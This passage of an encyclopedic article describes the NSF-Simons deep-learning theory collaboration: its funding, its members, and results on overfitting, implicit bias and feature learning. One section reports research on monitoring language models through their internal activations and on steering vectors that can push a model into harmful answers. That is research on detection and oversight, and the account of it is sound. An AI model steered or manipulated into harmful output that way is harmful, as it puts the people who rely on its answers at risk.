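# The NSF-Simons Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning: its members, institutions and leadership

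## How the Collaboration was founded, funded and led

The Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning is a group of eleven researchers at eight institutions who study why deep learning works. Peter Bartlett, a professor of statistics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, directs it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, began funding it in September 2020 through their joint programme, Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning (MoDL).

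Deep learning is a way for computers to learn from examples using artificial neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers could build networks that worked well before anyone could explain why, and the Collaboration set out to find a mathematical explanation.

### The puzzle and the three hypotheses

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, people supply examples, such as correctly labeled photographs, and run a procedure that changes the parameters until the network's answers match the labels. The usual procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change in the parameters that lowers the error fastest. If θ stands for all the parameters and L(θ) for the error on the training examples, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which L increases fastest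 and η is a small step size. The aim of training is generalization, which means predicting well on data not used in training.

Statisticians have long taught that fitting the examples too closely spoils generalization. Suppose ten measurements lie near a straight line, each slightly off because of random error, or noise. A straight line has two parameters and misses most of the points slightly. A polynomial with ten parameters can pass through every point, but it usually has to swing up and down between them, so it will probably predict an eleventh measurement poorly. It has fitted the noise along with the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. The textbook advice is to keep the model small for the amount of data or penalize extreme solutions (regularization), and to be suspicious of a perfect fit.

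Large neural networks often predict well despite going against this advice. They are overparametrized, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data. They can interpolate, or fit the training data exactly, including noise and wrong labels, and still predict well on new data. Theorists speak of benign overfitting when interpolating noisy data does little harm to generalization. Bartlett said that much of the craft behind modern machine learning "contradicts a lot of our classical understanding of statistical methodology" in Berkeley's press release on the award, which BigDATAwire reprinted as *UC Berkeley to Lead $10M NSF/Simons Foundation Project Studying Theoretical Basis* (2020). Bin Yu, the Collaboration's other Berkeley member, said that understanding deep learning matters in practice because people already use it on medical images and to study heart disease,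 where the stakes are too high for methods that nobody understands.

The group bases its research plan on three hypotheses, which appear on the Simons Foundation's web page for the programme, *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning*.

One idea is that overparametrization makes optimization, the search for parameters that give a low error, efficient. Gradient descent only moves downhill from its current point, so on an error surface with many hollows it could get stuck in a shallow one. On this view, surplus parameters create so many exact fits that gradient descent reliably reaches one.

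Another is that interpolation together with implicit regularization produces generalization. Many settings of the parameters can fit the data equally well, so it matters which one training finds. Implicit regularization (or implicit bias) is the tendency of a training method to reach certain of these solutions even though nothing in the training objective favors them. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and a single training example that requires a + b = 2. The pairs (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from (0, 0), always changes a and b by the same amount, so it ends at (1, 1). This is the exact fit with the smallest a² + b², although the squared error includes no penalty on large parameter values. Determining whether the solution found by training also predicts well is a separate and much harder problem.

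The remaining hypothesis is that depth, the number of layers, lets a network represent richer functions through compositionality, the building of complicated operations out of simple ones, each applied to the previous one's output. For example, squaring a number ten times in a row raises it to the 1,024th power. Depth is also relevant to feature learning, in which a model learns during training which aspects of its input matter, such as the shape of an animal's ears rather than the colour of the grass behind it.

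Each of the three hypotheses addresses a different way a learning method can fail. The search may never find a good fit, the fit may not carry over to new data, or no setting of the parameters may work well. In 2020 the hypotheses were still loosely worded conjectures. The group planned to state them precisely and study them as general mathematical phenomena, without tying them to one kind of network, so it also expected results about older statistical tools such as decision forests, which combine the answers of many branching sets of yes-or-no questions.

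### The call of January 2020

The programme began on 30 January 2020, when the National Science Foundation posted a one-time call for proposals, *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* (NSF 20-540). Applicants had until 27 March to send a letter of intent with a one-paragraph overview and a full list of senior staff, and until 30 April to send the proposal. The funders planned to support at most two teams, for up to five years each.

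Its most distinctive condition was that each team had to show substantial contributions from the mathematics, statistics, electrical engineering and theoretical computer science communities. The NSF reasoned that the open problems, including approximation, causal inference and optimization in high dimensions, needed a joint effort from all four. It also told reviewers to check that the investigators' expertise was complementary and that each investigator had a clear role.

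Every proposal also had to include a management and collaboration plan and an evaluation plan, each no more than five pages long. In the management and collaboration plan, applicants named the leaders, described each one's duties and expected contributions, and explained how the group would work together. In the evaluation plan, they explained how they would measure progress quantitatively and qualitatively.

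No one could appear on more than two proposals as principal investigator or other senior staff, and the limit also covered postdoctoral researchers named in a proposal. If someone exceeded it, the NSF would return, without review, every proposal submitted after the first two. Unpaid consultants were exempt. Institutions could join any number of proposals, which allowed Berkeley and Stanford to have people on both winning teams. No one appears on both teams' membership lists, though the rule would have allowed it.

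The NSF ran the review. Simons Foundation staff suggested reviewers and observed the panels. The successful teams then resubmitted their proposals to the foundation. Bartlett recalled that his group had worked out its proposal in online meetings. Berkeley announced the result on 25 August 2020, less than four months after the deadline.

The other winner was THEORINET (Transferable, Hierarchical, Expressive, Optimal, Robust, Interpretable NETworks). René Vidal directed it, at first from Johns Hopkins University. It was the larger team, with sixteen investigators, and its programme leaned more towards engineering. Its members planned to analyse existing networks and training methods, design new architectures, and study how a network might transfer what it has learned from one task to another.

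Emmanuel Candès of Stanford was a principal investigator of THEORINET, though some lists place him in the Collaboration. The teams are easy to confuse because they shared a programme, two campuses and their annual meetings. A speaker's biography from ICLR, a machine learning conference, adds to the confusion by listing Vidal as director of the "NSF-Simons Collaboration on the Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning", which is nearly the Collaboration's name.

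In 2021 the National Science Foundation replaced the joint call with *Stimulating Collaborative Advances Leveraging Expertise in the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations*, a competition in which the Simons Foundation took no part.

### The money

According to the call, the NSF expected to have $10 million for the two projects over five years, and the Simons Foundation offered up to $10 million more. The combined maximum of $20 million allowed $10 million per team, which matches the call's ceiling of $2 million per team per year. Each team would receive two separate awards of equal size, one from each funder, so a team with the full amount would get $5 million from the NSF and $5 million from the Simons Foundation.

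Both teams received the full amount, which the National Science Foundation put at $10 million each over five years in its announcement of the winners, *NSF, Simons Foundation partner to uncover foundations of deep learning*.

EPFL, the Swiss university in Lausanne and one of the Collaboration's own institutions, published a different figure. Its article *Emmanuel Abbé part of team that wins deep-learning research award* described a grant of $10 million in total, which the two teams would split. Each team would then have had $5 million, or $1 million a year, half of what the NSF announced. This conflicts with Lerner (2020), *Penn Researchers Join NSF-Simons Foundation Collaboration on the ‘Foundations of Deep Learning’*, which reports that the other team, THEORINET, in which the University of Pennsylvania took part, also had $10 million over five years. EPFL's writer may have mistaken one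 funder's half for the total, since each funder planned to put $10 million into the whole programme.

The NSF's award to Berkeley is number DMS-2031883 (DMS is the agency's Division of Mathematical Sciences), and the matching Simons Foundation award is number 814639. Grantome, a site that copies public grant records, gives the NSF award a budget period from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2025 and lists $2 million for fiscal year 2020. That figure is probably a first instalment, because the expected award type in the call was a continuing grant, which the NSF pays in stages.

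Applicants had to prepare half of the budget under each funder's rules, and the rules on overheads differ. The June 2026 version of the Simons Foundation's *Policies & Procedures* limits overheads to 20 percent of most direct costs. American research universities usually charge federal agencies considerably more, so the Simons half probably bought more research for the same money.

### Members and their roles

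The Simons Foundation lists the following investigators, with the posts they held at the time of the award.

| Investigator | Institution at the award | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Bartlett | University of California, Berkeley | Director |
| Bin Yu | University of California, Berkeley | Co-investigator |
| Emmanuel Abbé | EPFL, Lausanne | Principal investigator |
| Mikhail Belkin | University of California, San Diego | Principal investigator |
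| Amit Daniely | Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Principal investigator |
| Andrea Montanari | Stanford University | Principal investigator |
| Alexander Rakhlin | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Principal investigator |
| Elchanan Mossel | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Co-investigator |
| Nike Sun | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Co-investigator |
| Roman Vershynin | University of California, Irvine | Principal investigator |
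| Nathan Srebro | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Principal investigator |

The programme of the 2025 joint meeting, the Simons Foundation's *2025 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting*, lists Bartlett and Yu as still at Berkeley and Srebro as still in Chicago. Vidal, on the other team, had left Johns Hopkins for the University of Pennsylvania.

The Simons Foundation's policies define the titles in the table, although the 2026 wording may differ in detail from the rules that applied in 2020. A principal investigator (PI) has the authority to direct the project and is responsible to both the institution and the foundation for its proper conduct and reporting. A co-investigator is a senior researcher who helps develop or carry out the science but does not have that overall responsibility. Berkeley's press release calls Yu a "co-PI", which is the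 NSF's term and not one the Simons Foundation uses.

The director is a PI with extra duties. Under the Simons rules, he represents the leadership team to the foundation, reports on the whole group's scientific progress, and submits the other PIs' reports, which are mostly administrative, with his own. He is not their employer or line manager. Each PI is fully accountable under the policies, however many PIs there are, and each institution that receives money files its own financial statement. Formally, the Collaboration looks more like a federation of eight research groups than a single laboratory.

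Berkeley was nevertheless meant to be its centre. According to the university's press release, most of the research and teaching would take place in structured programmes on different themes at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. The institute, a research centre on the Berkeley campus, is separate from the Simons Foundation in New York and hosts 60 to 70 scientists at a time for semester-long programmes. Bartlett was its associate director, which made it a natural choice. EPFL planned a smaller hub, a "training center" for visitors, talks, workshops and summer schools. The group also planned to hire postdoctoral researchers centrally and to send them and graduate students on visits between the institutions.

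Two industry advisers were to add an outside view, one from Google and one from Mobileye, an Israeli subsidiary of Intel that develops self-driving technology. Berkeley did not name them or say what they would do. Their presence suited the funders' call, which asked for theory with some relevance to industry.

It is harder to find out how the group governed itself. The proposal included a management and collaboration plan, an evaluation plan and a detailed budget, but neither funder includes them in its public description of the award. It is therefore unclear how the members divided the money among the eight institutions or how they chose to measure success. The reviewers' reports are confidential under NSF rules, although applicants receive copies without the reviewers' names, and the call allowed the NSF to share these copies with the Simons Foundation. The rules also require the principal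 investigator to write a short report on the grant's outcomes for general readers after the grant ends, which the NSF publishes unedited.

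## The investigators who work on overfitting, training and generalization

Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari, Alexander Rakhlin, Mikhail Belkin and Nathan Srebro study how training finds models that fit their training data perfectly, and when those models still predict well on new data. Much of this work is older than the grant. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) traces the interest in perfect fitting, or interpolation, to a programme at the Simons Institute in spring 2017. By 2019, Bartlett, Belkin, Rakhlin and Montanari had all published on it.

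### Peter Bartlett

Bartlett took his doctorate at the University of Queensland. Before joining Berkeley, he held posts at Queensland, the Australian National University and the Queensland University of Technology, according to a biography from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. He became known for his work in statistical learning theory, which studies how much data a method needs to predict well, and co-wrote the textbook *Neural Network Learning: Theoretical Foundations*. His 2025 papers list both Berkeley and Google DeepMind as affiliations.

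Bartlett's main theorem on overfitting dates from 2019, a year before the award. It concerns linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, with more weights than training examples. Bartlett and colleagues analysed the weights that fit the training data exactly and have the smallest sum of squares, which are the weights gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. They asked when these weights predict almost as well as the best possible ones.

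The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions are left, in effect, once the k largest are set aside:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

Both formulas equal the number of remaining variances if those variances are all equal, and give a smaller number if a few are much larger than the rest. If k is the smallest number for which r_k is at least some constant times n, the noise adds k/n + n/R_k times the noise variance to the prediction error, up to constant factors. Bartlett and colleagues proved this as both an upper and a lower bound, so a better analysis of the same weights could not remove this error.

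Suppose there are n = 100 examples, one direction of variance 1 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.001. With nothing set aside, r₀ = 11, which is too small. Setting aside the large direction leaves a total variance of 10, so r₁ = 10/0.001 = 10,000 and R₁ = 10²/(10,000 × 0.001²) = 10,000. So k = 1, and the noise adds about 1/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.02 times its variance to the prediction error. The model has memorized the noise but spread it over thousands of directions that barely affect a prediction. If only 200 small directions shared the same total variance, n/R₁ alone would be 0.5.

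Besides noise, the bound includes a term for the error in capturing the true pattern, which grows with the square root of r₀/n. In the example this is √0.11, or about 0.33, so the theorem's guarantee is much weaker for the pattern than for the noise. Benign overfitting needs many small variances but a modest total, and these two requirements are hard to meet together. With infinitely many directions and a fixed data distribution, the variances have to shrink at almost exactly one rate, though many more patterns of variances work when the number of directions is large but finite.

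The theorem does not cover neural networks. Very wide networks with suitable random starting values behave almost linearly during training, but the theorem excludes even those because it assumes that the data are a linear transformation of independent components. Bartlett and colleagues described the extension to deep networks as an important open problem. Work on the linear case continued with Tsigler and Bartlett's *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020), which studies regression with a penalty on large weights. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) recovers the 2019 condition when the size of the weights is measured by their sum of squares. For some other measures of size, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

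Two February 2025 papers on classifiers acknowledge the Collaboration's awards. Once a classifier labels every training example correctly, scaling up its parameters can usually lower its training loss further. The parameters therefore grow without limit during training, and only their direction settles. Most earlier results about that direction require a homogeneous network, in which scaling all the parameters by a factor a multiplies the output by a^M for some fixed M. Modern networks are often not homogeneous, for example because they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

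Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, proved that the direction of the parameters θ still converges if the departure from homogeneity grows more slowly than the network's output and the training error is already small enough. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, which is the smallest value of y·f(θ; x)/‖θ‖^M over the training examples, where f is the network's output and y = ±1 is the correct label. These conditions hold at the best solution but can also hold at worse ones.

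This is much closer to practice than linear regression. The conditions cover ResNet, a standard image network, once its batch normalization is removed. They exclude normalization layers and softmax attention, and therefore the usual transformers used in language models. For gradient descent with steps of ordinary size, the proof also needs a smooth network, which rules out the popular ReLU function because it has a kink at zero. Convergence is also very slow. After t steps, the parameters have grown only in proportion to (log t)^(1/M). According to the Simons Foundation's summary of his talk at the 2025 annual meeting, Bartlett concluded that the path training takes matters as well as its limit.

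*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies that path in a simpler, linear model that outputs probabilities. It assumes Gaussian inputs and noisy labels generated by such a model. If gradient descent stops at the right moment, the trained model's probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. If it runs forever, they move toward 0 or 1, and the logistic error on new data goes to infinity because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

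Interpolation can require far more data than early stopping, even when only the error rate matters. For a class of problems in which few directions matter, Wu and colleagues proved that the error rate of every interpolating classifier exceeds the best possible rate by at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). Ignoring that constant, getting within 0.1 of the best rate would take e¹⁰⁰ examples. With early stopping, a number polynomial in the size of the problem is enough. The hypothesis that interpolation and implicit regularization together produce generalization therefore fails here, because the last stretch of training, which achieves the perfect fit, increases the error. However, the ideal stopping time in the theorem depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice.

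### The 2021 survey

The nearest thing to a joint statement by the group is *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint*, a long survey by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin that came out in March 2021, about six months into the grant. It restated two of the Collaboration's three hypotheses more sharply.

On optimization, they compared the parameters to unknowns and the training examples to constraints, and conjectured that fitting becomes tractable if and only if the unknowns sufficiently outnumber the constraints. On generalization, they conjectured that a trained network is the sum of a simple part, which makes the predictions, and a complicated part, which fits the noise and does little harm.

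An old method called kernel smoothing, which predicts by averaging the labels of nearby examples, shows how such a split can work. If an example's weight tends to infinity as the distance to it shrinks to zero, the curve must pass through every training point, but away from those points it still behaves like an ordinary average. The narrow spikes at the training points are the harmless part. Belkin, Rakhlin and Alexandre Tsybakov had already proved that a smoother of this kind can learn at the best possible rate. In linear regression, the simple part occupies the few directions of high variance, and the noise goes into the many directions of low variance.

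Bartlett and colleagues acknowledged that none of the results they reviewed showed that depth helps with optimization or generalization. They expected depth to affect which functions a network can express efficiently, but they did not address that question. Their network examples had two layers and mostly stayed in the almost linear regime. They noted that wide networks behave in an essentially different way when their starting values are smaller and perhaps more realistic.

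### Andrea Montanari

Montanari trained as a theoretical physicist at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa and worked in Paris before he moved to Stanford, where he is a professor. Before 2020 he was best known for applying methods from statistical physics to information theory and high-dimensional statistics. He often looks for an exact formula for the error in problems where other researchers only bound it.

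One of his subjects is the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model first becomes able to fit its data exactly. In linear regression it lies where the number of parameters p equals the number of examples n. Before the award, Montanari worked out the error on both sides of it with Trevor Hastie, Saharon Rosset and Ryan Tibshirani, letting p and n grow together in a fixed ratio. The simplest case, with independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, needs only a short formula. Noise adds p/(n − p − 1) times its variance to the prediction error below the threshold and n/(p − n − 1) times above it. For n = 100 this gives:

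| Parameters | Cost of noise, in multiples of its variance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Near the threshold, there is almost no choice in how to fit the data exactly, and the fit needs extreme weights. Far above it, there are so many exact fits that some have small weights. The 1,000-parameter model still predicts poorly, because its exact fit with the smallest weights loses, on average, 90 percent of the squared size of the true weights. In Bartlett's example, the important direction has a much larger variance than the rest, which protects it from this loss.

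For neural networks, even the location of the threshold is a research question. A network with d inputs and N hidden units has about N × d weights in its hidden layer, so counting unknowns would put the threshold near n = N × d. But the equations are nonlinear, and a solution may exist that gradient descent cannot find. According to the Simons Foundation's *2021 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* (2021), Montanari addressed both problems for two-layer networks and simpler models fitted to random data, and presented a toy problem that overparametrization makes easier to solve. He returned to thresholds in small networks at the 2022 meeting. These settings are simpler than those in practice, where data have structure that random points lack and networks have many more layers.

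### Alexander Rakhlin

Rakhlin earned his doctorate at MIT, did postdoctoral work at Berkeley and taught at the University of Pennsylvania before returning to MIT, where he is now a professor. Before 2020 he was known mainly for the theory of online learning, in which data arrive one item at a time and need not follow a fixed distribution.

His work on interactive decision making is furthest from the group's usual setting, where the training data already exist. A program that picks treatments or moves in a game gets feedback only on its own choices, so it has to balance acting well now against learning what will help later. Theorists measure its performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with always making the best choice.

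The Simons Foundation's *2022 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* (2022) includes Rakhlin's abstract on the decision-estimation coefficient, a complexity measure that he and his colleagues proved both necessary and sufficient for this kind of learning. The calculation starts from a current guess about the environment and lets the learner choose actions at random, with any probabilities. For each possible environment, it takes the expected regret and subtracts a multiple of the information that the actions would give about whether the guess is wrong. The coefficient is the result in the worst environment when the learner has chosen the best probabilities. A small coefficient means that choices with high expected regret also give the learner information. The same calculation also yields an algorithm.

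The theory allows complicated nonlinear models, including neural networks, which much earlier work did not. It addresses how many interactions a learner needs, but not how much computing time the algorithm takes or why gradient descent trains a network successfully.

### Mikhail Belkin

Belkin earned his doctorate in mathematics at the University of Chicago and taught at Ohio State University before joining the University of California, San Diego, where he is a professor at the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute. He first became known for Laplacian eigenmaps, a method he developed with Partha Niyogi for finding simple shapes in high-dimensional data.

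Shortly before the award, Belkin became known for double descent, the pattern in the table above, in which a growing model's error on new data falls, climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold and then falls again. He documented it with Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal for linear and nonlinear models. Belkin, Ma and Mandal had also found that kernel machines, a much older method, can interpolate noisy data and still predict well. Interpolation therefore could not fully explain the success of neural networks, and Belkin turned to something that kernel machines lack.

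A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new input with each training example. Its measure of similarity is fixed in advance, so it cannot learn which parts of the input matter. Recursive Feature Machines supply this ability. The algorithm fits a kernel machine f to the n training examples and then computes the average gradient outer product:

G = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(xⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ

Here ∇f(xⱼ) measures how sensitive the prediction at example xⱼ is to a small change in each input. For example, if there are two inputs and f(x) = 3x₁, the gradient is always (3, 0), so G has a 9 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm rescales the inputs using G or a power of it, fits the machine again and repeats. In this example, the next fit would ignore x₂.

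In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) tried this on arithmetic modulo 61, where numbers wrap around so that 60 + 2 = 1. They trained the machine on a random subset of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It fitted its training data perfectly at every round, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100 percent. Researchers had seen such delayed jumps, which they call grokking, in neural networks, but this experiment used neither a neural network nor gradient descent.

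The matrix G had been changing steadily all along towards a striped pattern that matches the wrap-around structure of the problem. When Mallinar and colleagues gave ordinary kernel machines random features with the same kind of pattern, the machines learned the task easily. This is good evidence that feature learning caused the jump.

The link to real networks is weaker. It depends on a conjecture that the weights in each layer of a trained network line up with that layer's version of G. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025), Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, including Belkin, pointed out that nobody had derived this from first principles, and built training problems in which it is provably false. They proved a different relation, which holds whenever training with a penalty on large weights has converged. The choice between the two relations hardly matters in practice. Over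 120 tabular datasets, a method using the new relation averaged 85.2 percent accuracy and one using the old relation averaged 85.1, compared with 83.7 for a kernel machine without feature learning.

Belkin's group also applied the method to language models. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained a Recursive Feature Machine on each layer's activations, the numbers that a model computes as it reads a text. The method needs as few as 64 labeled prompts to find a direction in each layer that corresponds to a concept such as dishonesty. They detected the concept by combining the readings from all the layers, and steered the model towards it by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model was writing.

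They tested detection on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), using seven benchmarks for made-up, harmful, toxic or untruthful content. On HaluEval, a test for made-up answers, the detector on Llama 3.1 was right 93.8 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that read the text and judged it, was right 65.2 percent of the time. On another benchmark, FAVA, the detector scored 68.4 percent and GPT-4o 66.9 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

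Much of the advantage seems to come from reading the activations, whatever the method, since plain logistic regression on the same layers reached 93.5 percent on HaluEval. Steering worked for concepts as different as programming languages and Shakespearean English, and it could also push a model into harmful answers. The team later published the work in *Science* as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* lists the NSF and the Simons Foundation among the funders. Of these five investigators' results, this one comes closest to networks that people actually use, but it is experimental and has no theorem to support it.

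Belkin has argued that such findings are not enough, and that a mathematical theory of deep learning is "necessary for a successful AI transition" and may be within reach. In his abstract for the Simons Foundation's *2023 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* (2023), he wrote that no technology had ever spread so widely and so fast while people understood so little of its fundamentals. He proposed to build the theory from infinitely wide networks, with feature learning added. His steering work supports the weaker claim that attempts at a theory produce useful tools, but it does not show that a complete theory is necessary, since the tools work without one.

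### Nathan Srebro

Srebro earned his doctorate at MIT and has spent most of his career at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, where he is a professor. He first became known for methods that fill in missing entries in large tables, such as tables of viewers' film ratings. Later he was among the first to argue that the training method itself keeps large networks from overfitting badly.

Srebro's best-known theorem on implicit regularization, from 2018, has Daniel Soudry as its first author and predates the award. It shows that if a straight boundary can separate two classes of data, gradient descent on the logistic error converges in direction to the boundary with the largest margin. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and the 2025 result by Cai and colleagues builds on it only indirectly. At the Simons Foundation's 2021 meeting, Srebro cautioned that much of what theorists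 knew about implicit regularization came from one family of methods, mirror descent, and asked whether this was narrowing their view. Two years later he posed a more practical question about overfitting: how much does a model lose by fitting all its training data, compared with the best balance between fit and simplicity?

Since then he has worked on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it. OpenAI researchers described the effect in 2023, using models such as GPT-2 to teach GPT-4. In his 2025 talk, which the Simons Foundation describes, Srebro showed that the effect does not require the student to have learned about the subject in earlier training. Both of his models are two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, and only the second layer learns. The teacher has few units and learns from unlimited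 data with the true labels, while the student has many units and learns only from the teacher's labels.

The student can outperform its teacher, but only if its training stops early, as a simplified calculation shows. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of each component of the labels by time t, where λ measures how strongly the student's features respond to that component. Suppose the true pattern has λ = 1 and the teacher's mistakes have λ = 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned about 99 percent of the pattern and 5 percent of the mistakes. With enough training, it learns the mistakes too and loses its advantage.

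Srebro and his co-authors also proved quantitative limits on how far the student can outperform the teacher in this model. The model gives the teacher unlimited data, which is a generous assumption, and freezes the first layer, so neither network learns features as a language model does. Other researchers have begun to relax the frozen-layer restriction. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), for example, studies weak-to-strong generalization through feature learning.

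## The investigators who work on depth, computational limits, probability and interpretability

Most of the results above are about what happens after training finds a good fit. Emmanuel Abbé and Amit Daniely study whether training can find one in a reasonable time, and Elchanan Mossel studies when a good fit requires many layers. Nike Sun and Roman Vershynin are probabilists whose methods apply to many kinds of large random systems. Bin Yu does the most applied work, on fine-tuning and on tools for explaining what a trained model does.

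### Emmanuel Abbé

Abbé earned his doctorate at MIT in 2008, taught at Princeton from 2012 and in 2018 joined EPFL, where he holds the Chair of Mathematical Data Science, according to his EPFL staff profile, *Emmanuel Abbé*. Before 2020 he was best known for work on error-correcting codes and for proving when hidden communities can be recovered from the links in a random network.

His work on deep learning mostly concerns logical functions, whose inputs are all +1 or −1. Only a few of the d inputs matter, and the network has to find out which. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two such functions:

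f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

g(x) = x₁x₂x₃

A linear method, which fits weights to features fixed in advance, needs at least on the order of d³ examples to learn either f or g. A neural network can learn f much faster, because it can find the inputs one at a time. Averaged over the other inputs, f equals x₁, so x₁ is correlated with the label and gradient descent increases the weights on it. The network can then find x₂, because among the examples with x₁ = 1, f equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which is correlated with x₂. It then finds x₃ in the same way. It can't learn g in these steps, because even x₁ and x₂ together give no information about the label without x₃, so it has to find all three inputs at once.

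*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) defines leap complexity, which measures this difference. To compute it, one writes the function as a sum of products, orders the products, and counts how many new inputs each one adds. The leap is the largest of these counts, in whichever order makes it smallest. For example, f has leap 1, g has leap 3, and x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2.

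Abbe and colleagues conjectured that a network trained on each example only once needs about d^(leap−1) training steps, and never fewer than about d. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, f would take 100 steps and g would take 10,000. A product of six inputs would take 10¹⁰ steps, but adding the product of the first three to it would cut this to 10⁴. In one experiment they trained a network on a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly each time the network learned the next group of inputs.

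They proved only part of this. The 2022 theorem shows that two-layer networks, in one particular scaling, can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to d only if its leap is 1. Functions with leap 1 can be learned this way, with rare exceptions such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this function unchanged, so the network cannot distinguish the two pairs. For larger leaps, the 2023 paper proves that training succeeds for certain nested sums with Gaussian inputs, when the network is trained one layer at a time with limits on the weights. Both papers acknowledge the award.

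Seeing each example only once makes some functions much harder to learn. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two steps on the same batch of Gaussian data can find the relevant directions of many functions with large leaps. In a simulation with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples, a network found the direction behind a cubic function in two steps, while a network trained on fresh data did not. The result disproved a conjecture in the 2023 paper about how much reusing data could help. However, g is still hard to learn with reused data, because reversing the signs of two of its inputs leaves the label unchanged, and the new method also fails on functions with this kind of symmetry.

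The size of the training steps seems to matter as well as the reuse of examples. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) points out that training on the full dataset with infinitely small steps reuses every example, yet the best known guarantees for it still depend on a close relative of the leap. Neural networks are also not the only models that can learn low-leap functions. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) proves that a kernel method can learn them by repeatedly reweighting its inputs, much as Belkin's Recursive Feature Machines do. The leap is best understood as a measure of difficulty for algorithms that learn only from correlations between the label and functions of the input, as *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (2025) also describes it.

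Abbé's other main question is what a network does with inputs of a kind that never occurred in training. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, gave the example of a majority vote among three people, where the first two never both vote no in the training data. The correct rule is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, which contains a product of three inputs. The training data also fit

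(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2,

which needs only products of two. If the first two people vote no and the third votes yes, the simpler formula gives +1, although the majority is −1.

Abbe and colleagues proved that three simple kinds of model are biased toward such low-degree solutions, which avoid products of many inputs wherever the data allow it. Two of the three proofs cover only linear networks. In experiments with 15 inputs, the same bias was strong in transformers that read the whole input at once and weaker in ordinary multilayer networks. This bias is a form of implicit regularization, but it can lead to wrong answers. Suppose a model learns the product of five inputs from examples with at most two −1s. The quadratic formula that fits these examples gives 7 for an input with three −1s, where the right answer is −1. The bias helps explain why networks often fail on longer versions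 of problems they have learned.

The same preference can also speed up training. A network could not learn the product of 30 inputs from as many as 100,000 examples in random order, but it succeeded after training first on examples with few −1s and then gradually on the rest. The preference is sometimes weaker in transformers that read from left to right, as most language models do. When Abbe and colleagues removed the usual markers of position from such a transformer, it kept about half of the higher-degree term in two of the eight arrangements of the inputs they tried. EPFL and Apple funded this work. The paper does not acknowledge the Collaboration's award, but Abbe presented the work at the 2023 annual meeting. He and others later proposed a measure of difficulty designed for transformers in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024).

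### Amit Daniely

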